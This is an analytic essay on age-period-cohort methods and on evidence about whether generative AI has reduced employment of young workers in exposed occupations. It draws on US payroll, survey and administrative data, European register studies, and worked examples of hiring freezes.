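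The main analysis uses a hierarchical model with random cohort effects, the kind that tends to push the cohort slope towards zero. The study acknowledges this, and adds a bounding analysis of two of the surveys as a check. It makes three assumptions about the slopes:

- exclusion rises with age
- exclusion falls over calendar time
- later cohorts are less excluded than earlier ones

The bounding analysis already assumed that exclusion rises with age and has fallen over time, so its bounds reproduce these main findings, which the study then describes as robust. The analysis could have contradicted them only if no set of slopes had satisfied all three assumptions. That was unlikely, because internet use was spreading at every age and older people used it less.

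The finding about age depends on its assumption more than the finding about time does. By the study's main estimates for the largest survey, the odds of exclusion for someone aged 45 in 2010 had fallen by about 90% by 2022, when that person was 57. People therefore became much less excluded as they got older, and the age and period slopes sum to well below zero. The claim that ageing itself raises exclusion requires a period effect strong enough to outweigh it. An age slope of zero would fit the data equally well if the improvement over time were somewhat smaller and later cohorts were less excluded, which agrees with the study's other two assumptions.

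The fall in exclusion over time has better support. If ageing does not reduce exclusion, the large fall within each cohort must come from the period slope, so the researcher does not need to assume that slope's sign. The assumption about ageing is plausible, since health and cognitive problems make devices harder to use.

Some of the study's findings about cohorts do not depend on the signs. People born from 1950 to the mid-1950s were more excluded than those born just before or after. This is a bend in the cohort pattern, so it is the same in every solution on the line. The study links the bend to the famine and the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted that group's childhood and schooling.

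A similar study of AI might assume that older workers use AI less because of their age, and then find that ageing reduces AI use. To avoid this, it could report its ranges with and without each assumption. If a conclusion disappears without one of the assumptions, the study has in effect assumed that conclusion.

### Measuring the causes

Researchers can also narrow the answer by measuring the steps through which age, period or cohort affects the outcome, as Winship and Harding (2008) propose in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*. Any protection that age gives a worker's job is indirect, perhaps through years of experience, and a late birth year might matter through schooling with AI. Experience is not an exact function of age, since people start work at different times and take breaks, so measuring it adds information that age, year and birth year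 don't contain.

The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's front-door criterion, which he illustrates with smoking and cancer. Smokers may differ from nonsmokers in their genes or surroundings, which makes it hard to measure the effect of smoking directly. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, a researcher can estimate how much tar smoking deposits and how much that tar raises the risk, then multiply the two.

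The same multiplication can fill in the missing number in the invented table. Suppose age affects the exposure gap only through experience. Among job-seekers of the same age in the same year, each extra year of experience narrows the gap by 1.5 points, and people gain an average of 3 years of experience for every four years they get older. The age slope is then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the identified combinations give slopes of −0.5 for period and −1.5 for cohort.

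Another way to separate the three effects, unlike the calculation above, is to measure why calendar time or birth year matters. Winship and Harding show that it is enough to measure every important cause associated with one of the three variables and enter the other two directly. The measured causes must also vary independently of age, period and cohort, or at least not be linear functions of them.

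They tested the approach on political alienation, using surveys of 1,705 married white American men aged 29 to 56 in presidential election years from 1956 to 1980. The outcome was whether a man agreed that public officials did not care much what people like him thought. A simple model, in which year affected the outcome only through employment, age only through church attendance and birth cohort only through education, failed their tests of fit. A fuller model passed after they added the Watergate scandal, the party of the president, the unemployment rate and cohort size.

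They then used it to compare men born in 1936–1939 and surveyed in 1976 with men born in 1908–1911 and surveyed in 1960. The change in year raised alienation by 0.89 on the model's scale, mostly through Watergate and the president's party. The part attributed to party is doubtful because the study counts 1976 as a year without a Republican president, but Gerald Ford, a Republican, was in office. Later birth lowered alienation by 0.16, mostly through education, and age made almost no difference. Six conventional models, each of which dropped one variable or set two categories equal, gave cohort effects from −0.59 to 1.09 for the same comparison.

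Researchers can test the fit of a model based on measured causes. This is its main advantage over an equality constraint, since all such constraints fit the data equally well. The researcher adds categories for age, year and birth cohort to the equation and checks whether they improve the predictions. If they do, the list of causes is incomplete.

Such a test can still miss a straight-line effect of age that nobody measured. In the experience example, the equation already includes year and birth cohort, and age is the difference between them. Adding age categories would therefore improve the fit only if the unmeasured effect of age departed from a straight line.

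### Where measured causes go wrong

In *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age-Period-Cohort Models*, Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017) tested the approach on simulated data modelled on deaths from cardiovascular disease and demonstrated three realistic ways it can fail: the list of measured causes may be incomplete, the researcher may not allow for a cause being affected by more than one of age, period and cohort, and something unmeasured may influence both a cause and the outcome. All three are likely in a study of AI and work.

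Experience is probably not the only reason that age matters. Employers may also trust a 30-year-old more than a 22-year-old with the same experience. If this narrows the gap by another 1 point per step, the true slopes are 5.5 for age, −1.5 for period and −0.5 for cohort. A researcher who measures only experience would still report slopes of 4.5, −0.5 and −1.5, making the decline from one cohort to the next look three times as steep as it is.

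Experience may also depend on more than age. If companies hire fewer beginners, a typical 26-year-old in 2026 will have less experience than a typical 26-year-old had in 2022. Suppose average experience at each age drops by half a year with every survey. The drop could come from calendar year or birth cohort, and a table of average experience by age and year has the same identification problem as the table of gaps. If the drop comes from calendar year, people gain 3 years of experience per age step, and experience contributes 4.5 to the age slope. If it comes from birth cohort, they gain 2.5 years, and experience contributes 3.75.

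Finally, people with more experience at a given age differ from others in ways that surveys may not record. Capable workers, for example, may find jobs earlier and keep them, and they would have been safer from AI anyway. If a year of experience really narrows the gap by 1 point instead of 1.5, the age slope is 3 and the cohort slope is −3, twice the reported figure.

The same problem could be severe for schooling with AI. Schools that adopted AI early may have had more money or better teachers, so their pupils might have done well in exposed jobs without it. Comparing schools that received AI tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their pupils would be more convincing. Even then, people born in 2004 differ from people born in 1996 in ways other than schooling with AI, such as having spent part of their school years in the pandemic.

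Combining measured causes with bounds makes these problems less damaging. Winship and Harding do this for church attendance, which in their model depends on year and age but might also depend on birth cohort. If all three affect alienation through attendance, and in the same direction, each could account for anywhere from none to all of the total effect of 0.056. The period effect is then between 0.85 and 0.90, which is still by far the largest.

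In the invented table, the effect of experience could similarly set a minimum for the age slope. Suppose a researcher has good evidence that experience adds 4.5 points to it, and assumes that the other effects of getting older between 22 and 30 do not widen the gap. The age slope is then at least 4.5, the period slope at most −0.5 and the cohort slope at least −1.5. Exposed jobs would be getting worse for everyone, and any disadvantage of later birth would be at most 1.5 points per step. Later cohorts could still be doing better, and ruling that out would require an upper limit on how much getting older helps.

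## What studies of young workers in exposed jobs can identify

Most economists who study AI and young workers ask whether, after November 2022, employment of young people in exposed jobs changed differently from employment of older people in those jobs and of young people in other jobs. They usually use a triple difference to answer this question, and they do not try to separate age, period and cohort slopes.

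### The triple difference

The calculation uses employment in four groups: young and older workers, in exposed jobs and in other jobs. At any date, let

R = [log(young, exposed) − log(young, other)] − [log(older, exposed) − log(older, other)]

The triple difference is R after the event minus R before it. Because of the logarithms, equal percentage changes count equally, regardless of group size.

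The 16% relative decline that Meng and Chen found comes from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, US government figures on private employment by industry, state and age. Between the year before ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, log employment of 22- to 24-year-olds changed by −0.143 in the most exposed fifth of industries and by +0.082 in the others. For workers aged 35–44 the changes were +0.023 and +0.069. So

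(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069) = −0.179

or −0.178 with unrounded figures, and a log change of −0.178 is a fall of 16%.

Anything that changes young people's employment by the same percentage in all jobs, such as more of them staying at university, cancels out. Anything that changes employment in exposed jobs by the same percentage at all ages, such as weaker demand for legal services, also cancels out. The remaining change is specific to young workers in exposed jobs, provided that R would otherwise have stayed the same.

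The result can be negative even if young people did not lose jobs. Meng and Chen repeated the calculation with the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, and got −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026. In those data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations hardly changed (+0.002). The result is negative because young people's employment grew in other occupations (+0.079), and because employment of workers aged 30–49 grew more in exposed occupations (+0.086) than elsewhere (+0.036).

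A slump in one occupation can also show up in the calculation as an effect of age. Suppose that young people in exposed jobs are mostly software developers, while older people in exposed jobs are mostly accountants. If a slump cuts software jobs by the same percentage at every age, the young group shrinks more than the older one, and the triple difference is negative.

Even a clean estimate cannot separate the effects of youth, inexperience, birth cohort and entry class, because the younger and older groups differ in all four. It also does not show that AI was the cause, because any other change after 2022 that affected young people in these jobs more than others would also affect the estimate.

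### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the exposure gap separately for each age band and use older workers as a check. Their data come from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. The study follows the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. A subset of firms goes back to January 2018. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the economists filled them in where possible from the same person's records in other months.

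The 19% gap compares the growth of two groups of occupations without a statistical model. The same calculation gave 15% on data up to July 2025. The headline figures in earlier editions of the paper were 13% and then 16%, which came from regressions that adjust for what was happening at each firm. Comparing the headline figures therefore makes the gap seem to have grown more than it has.

The gap also overstates how many young people are out of work. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample. Employment at these ages then fell by 11% in those occupations, which reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of this loss, and the total fell by 1.9%. That growth accounts for about half of the gap between the more and less exposed occupations.

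To compare age bands, the economists calculated the change in each occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026, then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. In the table, −0.10 means that employment grew 10 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. Each row after the first compares occupations that are similar in the respect named.

| Adjustment | 22–25 | 26–30 | 31–34 | 35–40 | 41–49 | 50+ |
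|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.048 | −0.014 | 0.001 | 0.031 | −0.009 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.062 | −0.036 | −0.011 | 0.025 | −0.009 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.066 | −0.043 | 0.015 | 0.021 | −0.027 |
| Share of college graduates | −0.091 | −0.045 | −0.015 | 0.013 | 0.000 | −0.029 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.044 | −0.031 | 0.014 | 0.008 | −0.029 |

Without adjustments, the gap is large at 22–25, small enough at 26–30 that it could be due to chance, and close to zero from 31 on. Subtracting the figure for 35–40 from the figure for 22–25 gives a triple difference of −0.18. The steep drop after 25 may reflect age, experience or birth year, since the bands differ in all three. Everyone in the 26–30 band in June 2026 was born before mid-2000, and most had probably been working for several years.

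The education adjustment halves the estimate for the youngest workers, from −0.18 to −0.09. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two numbers as a range. If AI replaces what people learn in formal education, a high share of graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect of AI and the unadjusted figure is better. The adjusted figure is better if something else has gone wrong for graduates since 2022. It is hard to tell from the data which is the case, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare. With all three adjustments, the estimate is −0.08, with a margin of error from about −0.19 to +0.03.

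Earlier trends also make the recent fall in young workers' employment hard to interpret. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, because office work survived the pandemic better. Their relative employment in these occupations has since fallen by about 30 points. The economists attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom and regard the other 17 as new. They argue that a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, but the decline went on for more than three years. This is a good reason to doubt that the end of the boom explains the whole decline, although the argument assumes that 2018–2019 was a stable baseline.

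The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from the Claude usage data, which separate tasks that people hand over whole from tasks they work on with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. The difference was 4 points at ages 26–30 and less than 2 points at older ages. Collaborative use had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth at ages 41–49. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but it was imprecise and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

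### Government surveys and records

The payroll sample contains too many large firms and too few shops, restaurants and hotels to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. For young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths between 2022 and 2024 was −0.132 in the payroll data but −0.022 in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero.

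The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at −0.231 and −0.213. Nearly all the difference between the sources is in education, health and public administration, where the payroll gap is −0.074 and the survey gap is +0.245. The Census Bureau also changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the survey's weights in 2024. Without weights, the overall survey gap becomes −0.047. The payroll findings are therefore well supported for white-collar industries, but the evidence does not justify applying the 19% figure to all young Americans.

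*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from administrative records on employers and their staff. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, while it was stable in less exposed industries. The fall was mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and the pattern appears in most sectors.

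Tucker also finds some signs that the triple difference for employment, hiring and separations had shifted around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT was released, job gains among young workers and hiring of young workers to replace people who had left dropped suddenly compared with older workers in the same industries, which an earlier trend would not explain.

The household survey gives a weaker and later signal. Meng and Chen found almost no triple difference from November 2022 to June 2025 (−0.018), and the −0.127 appears only after that. The −0.127 also depends on adding up employment across the country before comparing groups, which gives large occupations and states more weight. When each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the estimate is −0.020 and could easily be due to chance. The industry records pass the same check, with a national estimate of −0.162.

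### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen also applied the exposure ranking to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after them. The table gives changes in log employment for the 21 states with data for all three periods.

| Group | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
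| Ages 22–24, other industries | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The three triple differences are close given their standard errors of about 0.04 or 0.05. Chatbots could not have caused job losses in 2003 or 2010, so the exposure ranking evidently picks out industries that cut back on young workers in bad times for other reasons.

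This counts against the idea that Gen Z has a special weakness. The young workers at the end of these periods were born in about 1979–1981, 1986–1988 and 2000–2003. If smartphones, changed attitudes to work or a particular kind of schooling made Gen Z vulnerable in these industries, people born around 1980 should not have fallen behind at the same age, but they did, by about as much. If the cause is youth or inexperience, the pattern should recur whenever employers cut back.

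The comparison does not rule out lasting harm to a cohort. Each group of young people that enters work in a bad year may carry a loss for decades, which would mean several damaged cohorts or entry classes instead of one unusual generation. The triple difference shows that each group fell behind while it was young, but not whether the people born around 1980 caught up.

The comparison does not rule out AI either, since different causes can have the same effect on employment. In the earlier periods, exposed industries also lost older workers, whereas in the recent period their employment of older workers rose slightly, although that estimate is imprecise. The recent decline also happened without a recession. In 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that did not overlap the 2007–2009 recession, the triple difference almost always lay between −0.084 and +0.083. The decline after 2022 was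 therefore unusual, and AI is one possible cause.

To check whether exposure was the relevant difference between industries, Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels. Shuffling across all industries produced a triple difference as large as the real one in about 2 of 1,000 shuffles. Shuffling only within broad sectors, such as finance, produced one in about 12% of them. The effect of AI exposure is therefore hard to separate from the effect of belonging to a sector that had a few bad years for young workers.

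### Results from other countries and for recent graduates

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used monthly registers of all employees in Sweden and compared jobs within the same employer, so that a bad year for a whole company would not affect the result. By early 2025, relative to less exposed occupations, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% for 22- to 25-year-olds and 4.9% for 26- to 30-year-olds, and had risen 1.3% for workers over 50. Trends also differed before ChatGPT, but in the opposite direction for the young groups. Swedish law protects workers with longer service when employers make cuts, which could produce an age pattern without AI.

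Norwegian data show no clear effect of AI exposure on young workers' employment. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) follows all private-sector employment up to February 2026. At ages 21–30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 2% relative to the least exposed fifth after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from −2% to +6%. Employment of young software developers quickly fell behind, but employment in exposed occupations in general did not. The ten-year age band may hide a decline at 22–25. In every age group, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations had moved by 0.11 to 0.18 log points before ChatGPT, at least as much as afterwards, so Hernæs and Kostøl do not treat their result as proof that AI had no effect. A second Norwegian study, by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono, covers ages 22–25 from 2015 to March 2025 and found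 a slight decline that was not statistically significant, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*.

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workplaces adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) linked employment registers to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found the same decline in early-career employment as in the United States, but employment of young workers fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces.

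This is the strongest evidence against AI as the direct cause, though it has limits. The data end in December 2024, before much of the widening in the American figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms choose whether to adopt AI, that researchers measure adoption poorly, and that employers may change their hiring in anticipation of AI. For example, a company that has not yet bought AI tools may put off hiring trainees.

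Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for ages 21–29. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. French employers seem to be keeping their current staff and hiring fewer newcomers, which could be a response to AI or to uncertainty of any kind.

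If AI had sharply worsened the job market for beginners in 2026, that year's American graduates should have had trouble finding work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment in June, July and August among people aged 22–25 who had left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree. Their unemployment rate rises every summer, and the 2026 rise was not unusually large compared with previous summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had not been looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

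The result conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. Graduates who settle for work in a café are not counted as unemployed, but their absence from exposed jobs still contributes to the payroll gap. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four summers, of which only 2022 came before ChatGPT, so their method would detect a sudden jump in 2026 better than a slow decline since 2023.

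Findings of no effect are often less informative than they sound. In a second 2026 paper, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen point out that American workers used generative AI for only 4% to 6% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving at most about 2% of their hours. They found that neither of two employment comparisons covering workers of all ages could rule out the possibility that all the time saved had turned into lost jobs. Time savings this small also make it hard to see how AI could open a 19% gap just by doing young people's work, unless it saves far more time in junior jobs or employers are acting on what they expect it to do.

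### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the payroll pattern is the predictable result of the sharpest monetary tightening in four decades. Employers who face higher borrowing costs often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and young people depend more on new hiring than older workers do.

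The timing partly supports this explanation. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds it somewhat surprising that the decline started so early, when AI models could do very little. In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues looked separately at the seven months between the central bank's first rate rise and ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements in exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others in those months, and the further fall of about 6% after ChatGPT's release could be due to chance. Employment of young workers, however, fell mostly in 2024 and 2025.

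Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate for ages 22–25, from −0.179 to −0.178. They admit that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. A stronger argument is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

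Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, but finds no sign that they explain the rapid fall in hiring in the most exposed industries. Meng and Chen could not rule out monetary policy as an explanation with their own data, because their measure of sensitivity to interest rates worked poorly. Interest rates therefore probably contributed to the early part of the decline, but they are a less plausible reason why it continued into 2026.

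### Remote work

Many jobs that AI could help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that earlier research mistook an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reports that the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of juniors largely disappears once remote work is taken into account. One reason remote work may reduce junior hiring is that beginners learn from colleagues, which is harder at a distance.

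That would be an effect of career stage rather than age, since a 40-year-old who has just changed profession also misses out on advice from nearby colleagues.

Two other American studies give the explanation some support. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple, found that new workers earn less in occupations with much remote work than in others, and found no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

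In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work with the measure Lambert and Schindler supplied shrinks the estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds only from −0.179 to −0.152. Young people have also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicts a falling share of juniors among new hires. They think the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler rely on online professional profiles and job advertisements. The studies also define juniors differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age.

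Only two occupations in the least exposed fifth allow remote work, and few in the most exposed fifth do not. Because exposure and remote work go together so closely, small differences in data or definitions can change which one appears to explain a result.

### Schooling during the pandemic

Young people who were at school or university in 2020 and 2021 may have learned less, or missed internships and other early work experience. If employers in exposed occupations look for academic skills, they may now hire fewer of these people for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 after the education adjustment, which fits this explanation but also fits the view that AI replaces what people learn in formal education.

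Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and that in those occupations it extends to workers up to age 30. So a problem confined to university graduates cannot fully explain the gap. But the pandemic disrupted schools as well as universities, and weaker reading and arithmetic could matter more to employers hiring clerks than to those hiring roofers.

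Unlike interest rates, pandemic schooling is a cohort explanation, since its effects could stay with people born in certain years. A triple difference does not remove those effects, because they would fall only on the young group and would matter more in exposed jobs.

Disrupted schooling during the pandemic would also make the gap widen over time. People aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were between 19 and 23 when the pandemic began, so many had finished their education or were close to it. People in that age band in June 2026 were between 15 and 19 when it began, and most still had years of school or university ahead of them. The share of the age band whose schooling was disrupted would therefore have grown over time. The steady widening of the gap is evidence against interest rates as the cause, but it does not help to separate the effect of AI from that of schooling.

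The earlier recessions show that a gap of this size can open without a pandemic, but they don't rule out that disrupted schooling contributed this time. If it did, the gap should move up to the 26–30 band by 2030 as these people age. It should then disappear among 22-year-olds in 2038, when people born around 2016, who started school after the closures, reach that age. If AI's effect on beginners is the cause, each new group of 22-year-olds should face the gap for as long as AI can do the work that employers used to give them.

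## Fixed age bands and hiring freezes

The members of an age band change each year, and by June 2026 few of the people who were 22–25 in November 2022 were still in that band. The 2022 group was born between about December 1996 and November 2000, and the 2026 group between about July 2000 and June 2004. Only people born from July to November 2000, five of the 48 birth months in each group, appear in both.

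The 11% fall in employment at ages 22–25 in the more exposed occupations, reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compares mostly different people at two dates, so it does not mean that 11% of a group of young workers lost their jobs. By June 2026, workers aged 22–25 in 2022 were 25 to 29, and they accounted for 43 of the 60 birth months in the 26–30 band, where the gap is much smaller. Nearly everyone in the 22–25 band in June 2026 was 18 to 21 when ChatGPT came out, and many had not yet started work. The 19% gap therefore depends heavily on how many newcomers employers hired between those dates.

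The 31–34 band is also four years wide, so its members turned over just as quickly. But most people who turn 31 were already working at 30, often in the same occupation, so the band refills without much hiring. People who turn 22 have often just left education, and they don't appear in payroll data until an employer hires them.

### One freeze, one shrinking band

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, show how fixed age bands can mislead. They imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, its employers hire nobody at any level of seniority and lay nobody off. At the end of the year, the 22–25 band is 25% smaller and every other band is the same size.

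The table gives an example of this with 100 workers at each age. It also assumes that newcomers always start at 22, people retire after 65, and hiring returns to normal once the freeze ends.

| Age | Before | End of freeze | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 23 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
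| 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 26 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All 22–25 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| All 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |

During the freeze, the 26–30 band stays the same size because it loses the 100 people who turn 31 and gains the 100 who turn 26. The 65-year-olds retire and nobody replaces them, so the whole occupation shrinks by only 2.3%, from 4,400 to 4,300.

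When hiring resumes, the gap moves up one age each year. The 22–25 band stays 25% short for three more years, then recovers all at once when the gap passes into the 26–30 band and cuts it by 20%. In a table of ages by years, the gap runs along a diagonal, like a cohort effect, because the missing workers are the entry class that employers never hired.

A hiring freeze causes a larger percentage fall in headcount in a narrower age band. A one-year freeze removes one age from the youngest band, so headcount falls by 33% for ages 22–24, 25% for ages 22–25 and 11% for ages 22–30 (from 900 workers to 800). Two studies of the same freeze could therefore report very different falls if they use different bands.

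The youngest age band in Hernæs and Kostøl's Norwegian study covers ages 21–30. They describe their estimate of the relative decline in the most exposed occupations as an imprecise zero. If relative employment had fallen by 18% at ages 22–25, as it did in the American payroll data, and those ages held a fifth of the band's workers, relative employment across the band would have fallen by only 3.6%, assuming no change at other ages. An imprecise estimate could therefore miss a decline among the youngest Norwegians.

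### How a general freeze can open an exposure gap

A hiring freeze in every occupation would not cancel out of the exposure gap because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, the youngest band relies more on new hires in exposed jobs than in other jobs. A larger share of workers in exposed jobs start their working lives at 22 or later, because these jobs more often require a degree.

Suppose that the occupation in the table is highly exposed to AI, and that in a less exposed occupation everyone starts at 18, with 100 workers at each age from 18 to 65. Both stop hiring for a year. In the less exposed occupation, the 21-year-olds turn 22 and the 22–25 band stays at 400. The loss falls on ages 18–21, which a study of 22- to 25-year-olds does not cover. Older workers' employment is level in both occupations, so the triple difference is

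log(300/400) − log(400/400) = −0.29

even though AI played no part and both occupations had the same freeze.

Comparing jobs within one firm does not solve this. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues write in an article about their Swedish study that holding the employer fixed removes the effect of company-wide hiring freezes. That is true if a freeze shrinks the youngest age band equally in all of a company's jobs, but a firm that employed both invented occupations would still show the gap of −0.29.

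Real occupations differ less in starting age than these two, and staff turnover can have the opposite effect. Restaurant kitchens have low exposure but replace many workers every year, so a hiring freeze could shrink their young workforce faster than an accounting firm's. How much a general slowdown widens the gap therefore depends on how many people actually enter and leave each age band.

### Hires, separations and ageing

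An accounting identity links these flows to the size of a band:

next period's employment = employment + hires − separations + net ageing into the band

Net ageing is the number of employed people who reach the band's lowest age minus the number who pass its highest age. Studies that sort jobs by exposure also need a term for people who move between more and less exposed occupations.

In the table, the 22–25 band ends a normal year at 400 + 100 − 0 − 100 = 400 people and the frozen year at 400 + 0 − 0 − 100 = 300. Net ageing is −100 in both years. Employers have to hire 100 people a year, a quarter of the band, to keep it the same size, while the 26–30 band needs no hires.

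Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hires and separations in the payroll data. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were not employed the month before, so a hire can be a first job or a change of employer. Young workers' separation rates fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and fell at least as much in the most exposed, so layoffs do not explain the gap. Hiring rates for young workers in the two groups diverged after 2022.

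They also report that the rates at which people aged out of the bands, or moved between more and less exposed jobs, did not change meaningfully. This rules out causes such as an unusual wave of 26th birthdays, but it does not rule out Iscenko and Curto Millet's example, in which ageing is normal throughout and only hiring changes.

A further finding is that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the rate that normally replenishes the group, but did not do so for other workers. By the identity, though, a band that shrinks while ageing is normal and separations fall must have had too few hires. The finding therefore shows that the decline came from reduced hiring, but a general hiring freeze would produce the same result.

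Comparisons with groups that start work earlier are more useful. The gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18–21. Hiring rates in these groups normally differ less between exposed and other jobs, so a general slowdown should have produced a smaller gap. The 18–21 sample is smaller and its employment more volatile, but the result counts against the idea that starting ages alone produced the pattern.

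### Why hiring rates recover and gaps keep widening

Hiring rates can give a false impression of recovery. In *You're (not) Hired*, the hiring rate for young people in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the rate divides hires by employment, which had shrunk.

The invented occupation shows how this happens. Suppose that employers cut their yearly hires from 100 to 80 and keep them there.

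| Year after the cut | Hires | Size of 22–25 band at start of year | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 380 | 21% |
| 3 | 80 | 360 | 22% |
| 4 | 80 | 340 | 24% |
| 5 | 80 | 320 | 25% |

By the fifth year the hiring rate is back to its original 25%, although 20 fewer people get in each year than before.

After a single lasting cut in hiring, the band also keeps shrinking for four years, until everyone in it has entered since the cut. With this age structure, a cut of about 12% that began in November 2022 would have shrunk the band by 11% by June 2026. The steady widening of the American gap therefore suggests that hiring stayed low, but it does not show that conditions for beginners got worse every year. Interest rates could explain the widening only if they kept hiring down after they peaked.

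This gives a rough test for the coming year. If hiring fell in late 2022 and has stayed at that lower level, the gap should stop widening around the end of 2026. If it keeps widening through 2027, that would suggest hiring has fallen further.

### Whether the slowdown was general

Iscenko and Curto Millet support their example with 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, starting months before ChatGPT's release. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. This pattern fits a hiring slowdown at all levels of seniority.

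The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes the wider labor market as "low-hire, low-fire". Since April 2023, job openings and hiring have fallen while layoffs have stayed low. The employment rate has dropped substantially for 18- to 24-year-olds and barely changed for 25- to 64-year-olds.

But job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling. The company that supplied the advertisements also infers seniority from job titles and descriptions, so a "junior" role may not go to a beginner.

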